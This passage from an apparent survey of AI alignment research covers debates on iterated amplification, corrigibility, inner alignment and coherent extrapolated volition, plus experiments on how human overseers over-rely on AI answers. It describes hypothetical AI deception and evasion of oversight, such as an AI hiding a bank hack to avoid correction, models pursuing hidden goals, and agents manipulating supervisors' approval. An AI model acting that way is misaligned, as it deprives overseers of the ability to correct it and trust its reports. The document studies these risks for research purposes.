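In response, Christiano separated corrigibility from competence. Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks a bank, unaware that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano regards this as a failure of competence that a capable AI should easily avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. He hopes to find a small core of reasoning that never works against correction and becomes more competent as amplification proceeds, including at understanding users. Dai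 acknowledged using "corrigibility" in a different sense, and Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

Under Christiano's proposal, overseers should ask what to do when values V are only the best available guess at what the user values. Asking which behaviour is best according to V treats V as final, whereas if V is a guess, checking with the user may be worth the trouble. Similarly, an overseer should ask a helper for the advantages and drawbacks of the fastest way to make toast, not only for the method.

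Another participant in the discussion said that overseers who see a lot of information are competent but easier to corrupt. Showing them very little may protect them from corruption but leave them too limited to keep the user in control. No one knows whether some amount of information would make them competent and still be safe.

Small inputs may not make the whole tree secure either. Eric Langlois, who won $3,000 of the prize, argued that such a tree can carry out any computation, so a malicious input could work like a program that the whole tree runs, even though no single overseer reads anything harmful. Such an attack would also be harder to spot because each overseer sees so little.

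### Good parts and bad wholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who knows no Chinese but produces sensible answers in Chinese by following written rules for rearranging symbols. If the room as a whole understands Chinese, it does so even though the man doesn't. Yudkowsky adds that the man's preferences don't carry over to the room either, so he couldn't use it to order the food he likes.

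He imagines a large group of workers who each arrive knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then leave. He also imagines that together they invent an advanced technique for training neural networks. No worker understands the technique, so none can tell whether the system is using it for good or ill, and their good intentions cannot guide how it is used. The gardening subtasks in Xu and colleagues' experiment failed in a similar way on a small scale, since none of them was about deception.

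Christiano replied that he doesn't assume that good parts add up to a good whole. He thinks a system becomes misaligned because some process within it searches for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without creating one, and repeat. He agreed that this depends on whether people can break difficult thinking into parts, and hoped to settle that question with experiments on simple tasks.

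Yudkowsky sees exact imitation as the most promising part of the scheme because it avoids a common problem with training on a score. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would not add such behavior.

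The protection depends on how the copy is imperfect. An imitation of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent than him would probably be safe, but one that people merely couldn't distinguish from him might do anything they can't detect. Yudkowsky also thinks that very accurate imitation requires more ability than the original has. For example, writing a program that plays Go exactly like a particular master is harder than writing one that beats him. The developers would therefore need a very powerful AI, and some way to trust it, before they could begin.

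Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible. He relies instead on a smarter overseer who can inspect the weaker model's reasoning, and on methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

### The training target and the aim a model learns

Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment to explain how a model could give the right answers in training while pursuing some other aim. Outer alignment means that people would like a model that really pursued its training target. Inner alignment means that training produces a model that does pursue it. If X is trained to imitate H and the helpers, that target may be excellent, but training could still produce a model that pursues something else.

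Yudkowsky argues for this possibility by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left the most copies of their genes, yet people ended up with hundreds of other desires instead of that single goal. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Christiano answers that nothing in evolution was designed to prevent this, whereas developers can construct situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour, and can use an overseer almost as intelligent as the model in training. He also compares training for corrigibility to breeding an animal to be docile, which is easier than breeding it to care about one precise thing.

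Deception may be hard to detect directly, so Hubinger proposes checking that a model is "myopic", which would rule deception out. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it comes to the answer of HCH, the imagined unlimited tree of people, without considering what its answer will cause. A model that did consider this might give H simpler and less useful answers so that H would be easier to predict in the next round. Developers could also train the model to reduce the chance of catastrophe, as judged by the overseer and the current model, instead of only inspecting it from time to time. Both ideas require tools that show how a model reaches its answers, and the inspection has to catch deception before the model becomes good at hiding it.

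A more recent forum post, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, extends this worry to any attempt to correct errors step by step. It compares AI developers to engineers who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. The engineers quickly find and fix leaks and poor handling, but the ship also has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests cannot show whether it will, so the engineers need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The post argues that AI developers have no such theory of how a model will change after it has carried out large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Training away each visible fault may only teach the model to pass the tests. A corrigible AI would gladly report its faults, but it and its developers would both be guessing about its future behaviour.

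One response is to make corrigibility the model's only goal instead of hoping that it develops from short-term approval. Building on work by the researcher Max Harms, Potham (2025) proposes models whose sole objective is to empower a designated person to guide and correct them. Without a competing goal, such a model would have no reason to resist correction. The proposal remains almost entirely theoretical. According to Wilbin's introduction to an interview with Harms, essentially no training runs, benchmarks or other experiments have followed.

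### How teams of agents shift a trade-off

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about the amplification half of the loop. It compared a single AI agent with a team of copies of the same model. In the team, one manager split a programming task into eight parts, and eight coders each completed one part. The coders couldn't send messages to one another.

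One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000, and discharging one costs $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even a program that made no unnecessary treatments would cost

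(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

Since no program could meet both targets, each agent or team had to decide how to weigh missed cases against money. A fixed-goal design should leave this kind of value judgement unchanged.

The teams caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of five models from the AI company Anthropic, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An operator therefore couldn't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

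The main explanation for the sepsis results is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. On the news task, the behaviours explained the gap much less well.

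Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Together, these changes brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and close to it for most models on the news task. The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seemed to make them more cautious about their own parts.

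In a tree of helpers, too, each helper handles one part and may assume that someone else is checking the whole. The experiment also measures the step that worries Armstrong and Yudkowsky, because the same model with the same stated goals produced a different trade-off when it worked as a team. A new model trained on the teams' programs would probably learn that trade-off, and the next round would start from it.

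The comparison has limits. In Christiano's method, a person reads the helpers' answers and writes the final one, so that person is naturally placed to take responsibility for it. The AI manager in the basic team only handed out the parts. Some of the missed cases may also have come from faults that nobody tested for, rather than from a decision to save money. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and ran no training rounds, so the study cannot show whether a shift in the goal grows, stays the same or shrinks over time. The practical lesson for designers of such trees is to make someone responsible for checking the combined result.

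### Taking only advice that is safe to use

Adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, a design by the AI researchers Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski, changes the loop so that the person doesn't need to trust the adviser. The person consults a slightly smarter and possibly hostile adviser instead of copies of a trusted model. Rules determine which advice the person may use, and should guarantee that using it does no harm on average, by the person's own values. A new model learns to imitate the person and adviser working together, then consults an even smarter adviser.

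Wyeth explains the rules with a gamble. You can take a sure $6, or you can draw one of ten numbers at random. Each of the ten is paired with a hidden number, and you win $10 if a certain digit of the hidden number is 1, which has a 50% chance. Finding a hidden number is very hard, but anyone can check one once it's found. Without advice, the gamble is worth $5 on average, so the sure $6 is better.

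Now an adviser shows you some of the hidden numbers, and all of them win. How much this is worth depends on whether the adviser could have chosen what to show you:

| What the adviser can find | What it shows | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly all ten numbers | Seven winners | At least $7 | Gamble |
| Possibly all ten numbers | Five winners | Perhaps only $5 | Take the $6 |
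| Only a particular five | All five, which win | $7.50 on average | Gamble |

In the second case, the adviser may have found all ten numbers and hidden five losers. Someone who gave the unseen numbers even odds would calculate 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50 and be tricked. In the third case, the same calculation gives the right answer because the adviser could not have known which of the other numbers would lose. The cautious rule, which Wyeth and Demski call "cryptographic pessimism", is to assume the worst about anything the adviser could have worked out and withheld.

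In practice, the person might ask the adviser only for proofs of particular statements, and have a program check the proofs instead of reading them. The adviser could then influence the person only by providing a proof or failing to. The guarantee should hold whatever the person's values are, so nobody would have to write down human values. This addresses Armstrong's worry about persuasive summaries, because the adviser doesn't write any, but it also rules out most of the advice a city would want about its transit system. Wyeth hopes to extend the rules to less formal arguments, but most of the mathematics hasn't been done yet.

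The third case in the table also depends on knowing what the adviser cannot compute. Wyeth now doubts that the design is a workable plan by itself, partly because a language model may have done a huge amount of relevant computation during its original training. That makes it hard to set a limit on its possible knowledge. Even before having these doubts, Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25% if developers did everything right. Wyeth still thinks the design is useful as a simpler version of the problem for theorists to study.

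### Whether an imitation can keep learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the distillation step in this design, and his argument also applies to the original method. He accepts that a model can imitate what a person knows and does at one moment, but doubts that it can imitate how a person works out something new over weeks or months. If it can't, the first distillation would replace a person who keeps learning with a model that doesn't, which would greatly reduce the system's ability.

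Byrnes illustrates this with chess. Suppose a program improves by playing against itself until it reaches grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500. A second model then studies the complete record of that improvement. He is confident that the second model could not continue the process internally, without further training, and reach the superhuman level of 3500.

Wyeth agreed about the chess example but thinks a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn the way that person does. Current methods cannot do this. But developers will have to solve continual learning before they can build dangerously capable AI of any kind, and Wyeth expects the solution to work for imitation too. Byrnes replied that the solution might work only for systems that learn in some other way. An imitator could then remain limited and harmless while other kinds of AI became dangerous.

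Adding a separate learning method would restore the ability but put the goal at risk. Byrnes imagines a model that learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps improving by maximizing its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth would instead use only imitation, including imitation of how people learn, and not add a second objective. This preserves the safety argument, but the design requires a method that doesn't yet exist.

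In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) tries to save one of the ideas behind iterated amplification while remaining sceptical of the method. An AI that seeks its supervisor's future approval can get it by manipulating the supervisor. But if the supervisor, as they are now, judges each plan before the AI acts, a plan to brainwash them will score badly. Byrnes sees something similar in people who take pride in being honest. A man who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into praising him, because he can imagine how the friend would react to the trick.

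No supervisor could judge the billions of plans that an AI would consider, so the AI would need a learned stand-in for the supervisor. The stand-in might come to differ from the real person, and it couldn't judge plans that use ideas the person has never encountered. In the comments, Dai pointed out that there is no feedback to correct imagined approval when it departs from what is good. Byrnes does not claim to have a solution.

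## Choosing, instructing and training the people who judge

Iterated amplification assumes that the overseer, H, is trying to help whoever asked the question. The arguments about keeping a goal the same mostly concern whether H's good intentions survive many rounds of training. But H may be careless or too trusting, and the assistant model, X, will also learn from the judgements that result.

The mildest goal-changing designs try to change only people's attitude to judging, not their values. A developer can pick different judges, give them different instructions, pay them for accuracy or let them practise. The developer can also change what the AI shows them and when.

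### The overseer and the user

Christiano distinguishes between overseers, who make the decisions from which the AI learns to reason helpfully, and users, whom the finished AI serves. He usually pictures the overseer as an engineer at Google and the user as a visitor to the company's website. During training, the engineer answers questions such as what the AI should do to be corrigible to a particular user.

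The AI therefore serves the customer only as well as the engineer wants it to. Christiano accepts that engineers have imperfect motives, so the AI will probably be imperfectly corrigible, as already happens with other technologies. Dai pointed out that a company's AI would not help a customer break into a bank or let the customer modify it. He thought "helpful to the extent the company allows" described such an AI better than "corrigible".

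Developers can improve the overseers through better selection and training, but they cannot replace the users with wiser people, because the AI exists to help those users. Christiano expects most human weaknesses to remain even among overseers, so the method has to tolerate them. Dai worries that a small group of highly trained supervisors would hold great power, which could corrupt them.

### Experiments with people in every role

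Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should test oversight methods on people before AI is capable enough to take part. Many open questions concern human reasoning and bias, and only experiments can answer them. Until then, people can play the AI's role. In a test of debate, for example, two people argue and a third judges. Irving and Askell credited Ought with earlier work of this kind. They called for psychologists, economists and other social scientists to design such experiments, especially on questions that involve values. AI safety research at the time was often limited to video games and other simple tasks, where problems on the human side might never appear.

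Their main concern was that debate could amplify a judge's faults as well as strengths. A judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out could reach better conclusions, while one who welcomes flattering evidence could reach worse ones. They suspected that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it, though they called this only an intuition.

Repeated voting has a threshold of this kind. Suppose each layer takes the majority of three independent judgements from the layer below. If the first judgements are right 60% of the time, accuracy rises to 65%, 72% and then 80% over three layers. If they are right 40% of the time, it falls to 35%, 28% and then 20%. If the people who judge start near the threshold, small improvements in their accuracy could matter a great deal.

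### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who knows that a model is usually right starts out inclined to believe its answer, and may then check it less critically. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues ran two studies of this problem, reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed and stated their confidence, then questioned a GPT-3.5 model and could revise their answer. Participants knew the model was usually right, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its direct answer was correct on exactly three of the four. Half the participants also read an argument by the model for each option before the conversation.

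Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They resisted its mistakes to some extent, since the odds they gave its answer rose on average about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Someone who began undecided would end up 82% confident in a right answer and 69% confident in a wrong one.

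Reading both arguments made people more cautious. The odds they gave to the model's answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others. They scored 73% overall and the others scored 69%, which was not a clear difference. They were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their caution also made their stated probabilities less accurate overall. The model was right three times out of four, so when they doubted it, they were usually doubting a correct answer.

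Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 still got it right. The researchers read those 72 participants' conversations with the model and found that it had argued for the correct answer in 20 of them. In 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the answer from several replies. Catching contradictions will not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

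These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants outscored their chat assistant. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and found that, on the specialist exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Some of the participants' gain may have come from using their own answer when they knew it and accepting the assistant's answer otherwise. That strategy can beat both the person and the model working alone, but it doesn't require skill at judging arguments, and it will help less as models come to know everything their overseers know.

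The second study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a checklist GPT-4 had written for evaluating its answer. For a question about translating a sentence about crying at a funeral into Lojban, one suggested check was to look up the verb in each proposed translation.

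The lists did not help. Freelancers who had them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without. In the first wave of 67 people, those with lists did slightly but significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. The gap disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and also changed the instructions. The lists may have failed partly because their advice was poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested checks would help a non-expert.

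Researching a question also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, even in the wave where they were paid for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. For instance, a medical answer could describe the anatomy correctly and still recommend the wrong operation. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the questions that misled GPT-4 may also be ones where the easiest sources to find are misleading. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign some people to investigate the same questions before seeing the AI's answer.

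Ten people in the study worked without AI, though the researchers did not assign them at random. They averaged 73%, like everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled both good and bad judges towards the AI's own score of 75%.

The model's answer can't always be hidden from the overseer. An overseer who has to decide whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is truthful already knows the claim. Recchia and colleagues call the influence of knowing the model's answer an "implicit consultancy effect", and recommend testing oversight methods with people who already expect the model to be right.

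### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can do part of the work without telling the overseer what to conclude. In a later round of their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without AI help, and the others saw different parts of an AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. The researchers focused on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The AI had judged 60.5% of these correctly.

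| What individual raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The last figure follows from the other two in its row. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse than unaided raters when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance as still giving a wrong answer when the AI is right. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict reduced under-reliance the most but caused severe over-reliance. A verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. With evidence alone, raters had to draw their own conclusion, and the quotations could be useful even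 if the AI had misread them.

Showing raters two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance but did not help either. These raters scored 64.9%. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored most of it.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, took a majority vote on the 280 sentences, and used the AI's verdict on the rest. Accuracy on the full set was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% when the human votes came from unaided raters, and 91.3% when they came from raters who saw the evidence. Researchers call it human-AI complementarity when a combination beats both the people and the AI. But some of the raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so part of the last gain may have come from practice.

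Complementarity requires people and AI to make different mistakes, and Shi and colleagues found that they often do. On 12.7% of their 3,957 questions, panels of unaided people were right and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was wrong. The reverse happened on 15.5%. Human errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other. Always choosing the correct source would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But nobody can do this without knowing the answers, and the selection rules the researchers tried did no better on average than using whichever source was more accurate.

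One of the interfaces was meant to limit deference to Sonnet. It listed up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason, and left out Sonnet's confidence. Panels using it were right on only 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided panels. The share of all questions on which people could have corrected Sonnet therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Panels using the interface did 7.3 percentage points better than unaided panels on the questions Sonnet got right.

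The correct answer was often on the list. On one set of deception questions, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another option was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right option only 11% of the time. They could not see which option Sonnet preferred, but its written reasons for that option may have been more persuasive. In a test on plans for AI agents, accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while accuracy on safe plans rose. One would expect this if the interface made people more trusting but no more discerning. Other differences between the groups may also have contributed.

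Shi and colleagues conclude that evidence-focused help is a promising place to start, but they want researchers to test it on wrong answers that the AI is confident in. Jain and colleagues' method would never send those answers to a person, because it passes on only cases where the AI is unsure.

### Selection, warnings, bonuses and practice

General tests are a weak guide to who will judge well. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, accuracy correlated with numeracy at 0.25 and with skill at logical syllogisms at 0.15, and had no clear relation to two other reasoning tests. Even numeracy accounted for only about 6% of the differences in accuracy between people. In the second study, legal or medical experience did not clearly predict better answers. A developer would probably learn more from a trial on the task itself, given how widely the ten unaided people varied.

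*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* argues that overseers who split up tasks also need to understand AI safety concepts, because a split that looks sensible can still produce an incorrigible result. None of these experiments selected people for their wish to help a user, the attitude amplification depends on most.

Good overseers help only if a model can learn from them. Recchia and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on 72 records of how their two best researchers had worked. They then had it generate similar research for new questions, but GPT-4o's answers were no more accurate with this research than when it was simply asked. This was a small test of one technique, but the result is discouraging for a method in which X has to learn from how H works.

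Instructions are the easiest way to change an attitude. Jain and colleagues told raters that the AI was still learning, that they should be critical of it, and that its summaries could mislead them, and they repeated the warning on the screen. Despite the warnings, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. Every group with AI help got the warnings, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

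Bonuses had a limited effect. Jain and colleagues offered some raters an extra hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters were correct 67.1% of the time with the offer and 61.4% without it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse on those sentences. Their odds of answering correctly were about a third of those of unaided raters offered the same bonus.

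In Recchia and colleagues' first study, some participants knew they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate. The offer had no clear effect on their answers, and nobody earned the bonus. The bonus rewarded questioning that an AI could copy, so it gave participants less reason to get each answer right than paying them for correct answers would have.

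Practice looks more promising. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters for a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 difficult sentences, showing raters the AI's evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them its full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. An interface that helps beginners can therefore make experienced raters less accurate. But different people may have taken part in the two rounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of practice.

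Practice with feedback could work better than repetition alone. Raters would judge cases with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong, and learn the result after each one. They could then find out which kinds of mistakes the AI makes, which they can't learn from a general warning that it makes mistakes. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that human-AI teams do better after training on their respective strengths and weaknesses. However, the practice cases would have to resemble the real work, and developers may not know the answers to the questions where they most need oversight.

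### Asking for a judgement first

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers who study how people use computers call such interventions "cognitive forcing", because they make people think for themselves first. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, as do Shi and colleagues, who recommend trying it in oversight.

In both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, participants recorded a first guess before seeing the AI's answer, and still moved strongly towards that answer. Neither study had a group that skipped the first guess, so it is unclear whether guessing first made participants more independent. But people who know almost nothing about Lojban have little reason to stick with their own guess when given a fluent explanation for a different answer.

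A stronger version would have people research the question and reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's verdict. The system would save that conclusion, so a later change of mind would not erase it. If the person and the AI disagreed, a second overseer could examine both arguments without knowing which came from the AI. This would take more human time, which is already scarce, so a developer might reserve it for high-stakes questions and a random sample of the rest.

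### Correcting for what the overseer believes

Developers could also leave the overseer's attitude unchanged and allow for mistaken beliefs when interpreting the ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the mathematics of this approach. It starts from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, and people rated it highly. Ordinary training would reward this behavior, but a system with an accurate model of what the raters believed they had seen could reward grasping instead.

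Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour by its features, and assume that a person's rating adds up the value of the features they believe are present. A simplified version of one of their examples has two features, whether a program works and whether it contains a security flaw:

| Program | What it contains | What the overseer believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, no flaw | Works, no flaw | 3 |
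| B | Works, has a flaw | Works, no flaw | 3 |
| C | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −4 |

Let w be the value the overseer gives a working program and s the value of a security flaw. Program A's rating gives w = 3. If a developer matches ratings to what the programs really contain, program B's rating gives w + s = 3, so s = 0. The AI would learn from these two programs that security flaws don't matter.

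If the developer instead matches ratings to what the overseer believed, B gives only w = 3 and leaves s unknown. If s were positive, the AI would learn to add flaws. Program C gives w + s = −4, so s = −7. The developer can then value B at 3 − 7 = −4, although the overseer rated it 3.

The ratings determine the overseer's values if the features the overseer believes are present vary enough between examples. If they don't, background knowledge can sometimes fill the gap. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a developer wants to know what kind of stories a child likes, and knows that children who enjoy scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. The developer can then infer how much the child likes being scared from the child's reaction to moral lessons. But if overseers never notice a certain kind of flaw and the developer has no such knowledge, the developer cannot tell from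 their ratings how much they would mind it.

The approach fits a fixed-goal design because it tries to recover what people already want. But it depends heavily on knowing what they believe. If the overseer noticed the flaw in B and considered it harmless, the correction would replace a real judgement with the developer's mistake. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features people care about. They show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent the same values and ratings and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building it from a large AI model. Their work is theoretical, so it does not show whether such a model would represent overseers accurately enough.

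### Telling suspicion from better judgement

A new instruction or interface can change how much overseers trust the AI without improving their judgement. To tell the difference, researchers need their accuracy on right and wrong AI answers separately, as Shi and colleagues report it. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

| Overseer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
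|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Before training | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |
| More suspicious | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| More discerning | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

The suspicious and the discerning overseer catch the same number of errors, but the suspicious one rejects eight more good answers than before training. An overseer who accepted every answer would catch no errors, yet would score higher on overall accuracy than the overseer did before training.

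Researchers can measure trust in the AI by asking people for a probability before and after they see its answer. If training reduces the shift towards right and wrong answers equally, it has made people less trusting. If it mainly reduces the shift towards wrong answers, it has improved their judgement. To compare groups, researchers need to assign people at random, give each group the same questions, and include some that the AI confidently gets wrong. A later test without the special interface would show whether the change lasts.

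Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to rejecting a good answer and accepting a bad one. That may be reasonable for checking facts about strawberries, but an overseer who approves an AI agent's actions might rightly reject several safe plans to stop a single dangerous one. Before choosing which kind of overseer to train, the developer has to decide how many safe plans are worth rejecting to stop one dangerous plan.

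## Aiming at what people would want after reflection

Training and better instructions can make overseers more careful, but they will still judge by their current values, which may be confused or rest on a mistake. Some researchers have therefore proposed that an AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The AI, or a simulation, works out what an improved version of the person would want, and the AI acts on that, so no living person has to change.

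### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known design of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A person's volition is what they want, and extrapolating it means working out what they would want under better conditions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator and bring that, because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

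Yudkowsky would do this for everyone alive, with much larger improvements. People would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, understand themselves perfectly and have more self-control. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* quotes the original wording, in which we would also be "more the people we wished we were" and would have grown up further together.

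| Condition | Example | What it adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Your friend learns that there is no orange juice | Knowledge |
| Thinking faster and hearing all the arguments | Someone who wants revenge on a rival family learns what revenge does to societies over time | Reasoning |
| Knowing oneself | A campaigner against green shoes discovers that much of the motive is bitterness towards people who wear them | Self-knowledge |
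| Being the person one wished to be | A gambler who wants to stop no longer feels the urge | Character |
| Having grown up further together | Two hostile communities have shared schools for generations | Character and relationships |

Iterated amplification also tries to give the overseer more knowledge and better reasoning. It can add some self-knowledge too, since a copy of the assistant model could point out the campaigner's bitterness and leave them to decide what to do about it. Only the conditions that alter character clearly differ from amplification, because someone has to decide which part of the person should take priority. Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control raises this question.

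"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. Nearly everyone would want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would not interfere with pizza toppings, since people might never agree on them. The strength of a wish also counts, so a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could outweigh a majority that hardly cares.

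Giving weight to strong wishes can go badly wrong, depending on how the participants bargain. Under one rule, if the talks fail, the system picks a participant at random to be dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rewards people who want to harm others. Suppose they make up 1% of the population, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failed talks is

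0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is worse than getting nothing, so the other 99% would give up almost the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this is enough reason to reject the rule.

Yudkowsky's case for CEV starts from the idea that later generations may find our values as mistaken as we find those of the ancient Greeks. If the Greeks had built a powerful AI and given it their values, it might have pursued glorious deaths in battle. CEV would have let them use the AI to correct such mistakes. It might also help people who disagree now to settle on a procedure, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on how to measure it.

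The builders would have to decide whether to look at the result before the AI acts on it. Greeks who looked might have overruled it because its lack of heroic deaths horrified them. But if they hadn't looked, they could have missed a programming error that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky suggests letting one person look and answer only yes or no.

A related worry is that most people, even after reflection, might approve of keeping artificial minds as slaves. Yudkowsky proposes separately extrapolating the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and using those wishes to approve or veto the result for humanity as a whole. After a veto, the system would run again without the wishes of anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. A second veto would shut it down. This protects against one kind of disaster but gives the contributors a special say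 in what counts as acceptable.

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend CEV for a first attempt at advanced AI. He would start with a system that carries out limited tasks, partly because even phrases like "know more" are hard to define without making value judgements.

### From centuries of thought to a few days

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find the right goal instead of the goal itself. As far as Christiano knew, his definition was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

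A personal blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, summarizes the definition, which starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and a simulated environment where that person can reflect for centuries. The AI's goal, U, is whatever utility function (a formula that scores possible outcomes) the simulated person finally settles on. U is defined even if nobody runs the simulation, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is defined even if nobody counts them. The AI would estimate U as well as it could.

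The blogger objects that value judgements remain, hidden in the technical choices. Somebody has to choose whom to simulate, from what age, in what surroundings and for how many years. Even whether to include hunger is a difficult choice. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but someone who has never been hungry may care less about people who are. The blogger adds that people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has useful intuitions about how long to run a simulation.

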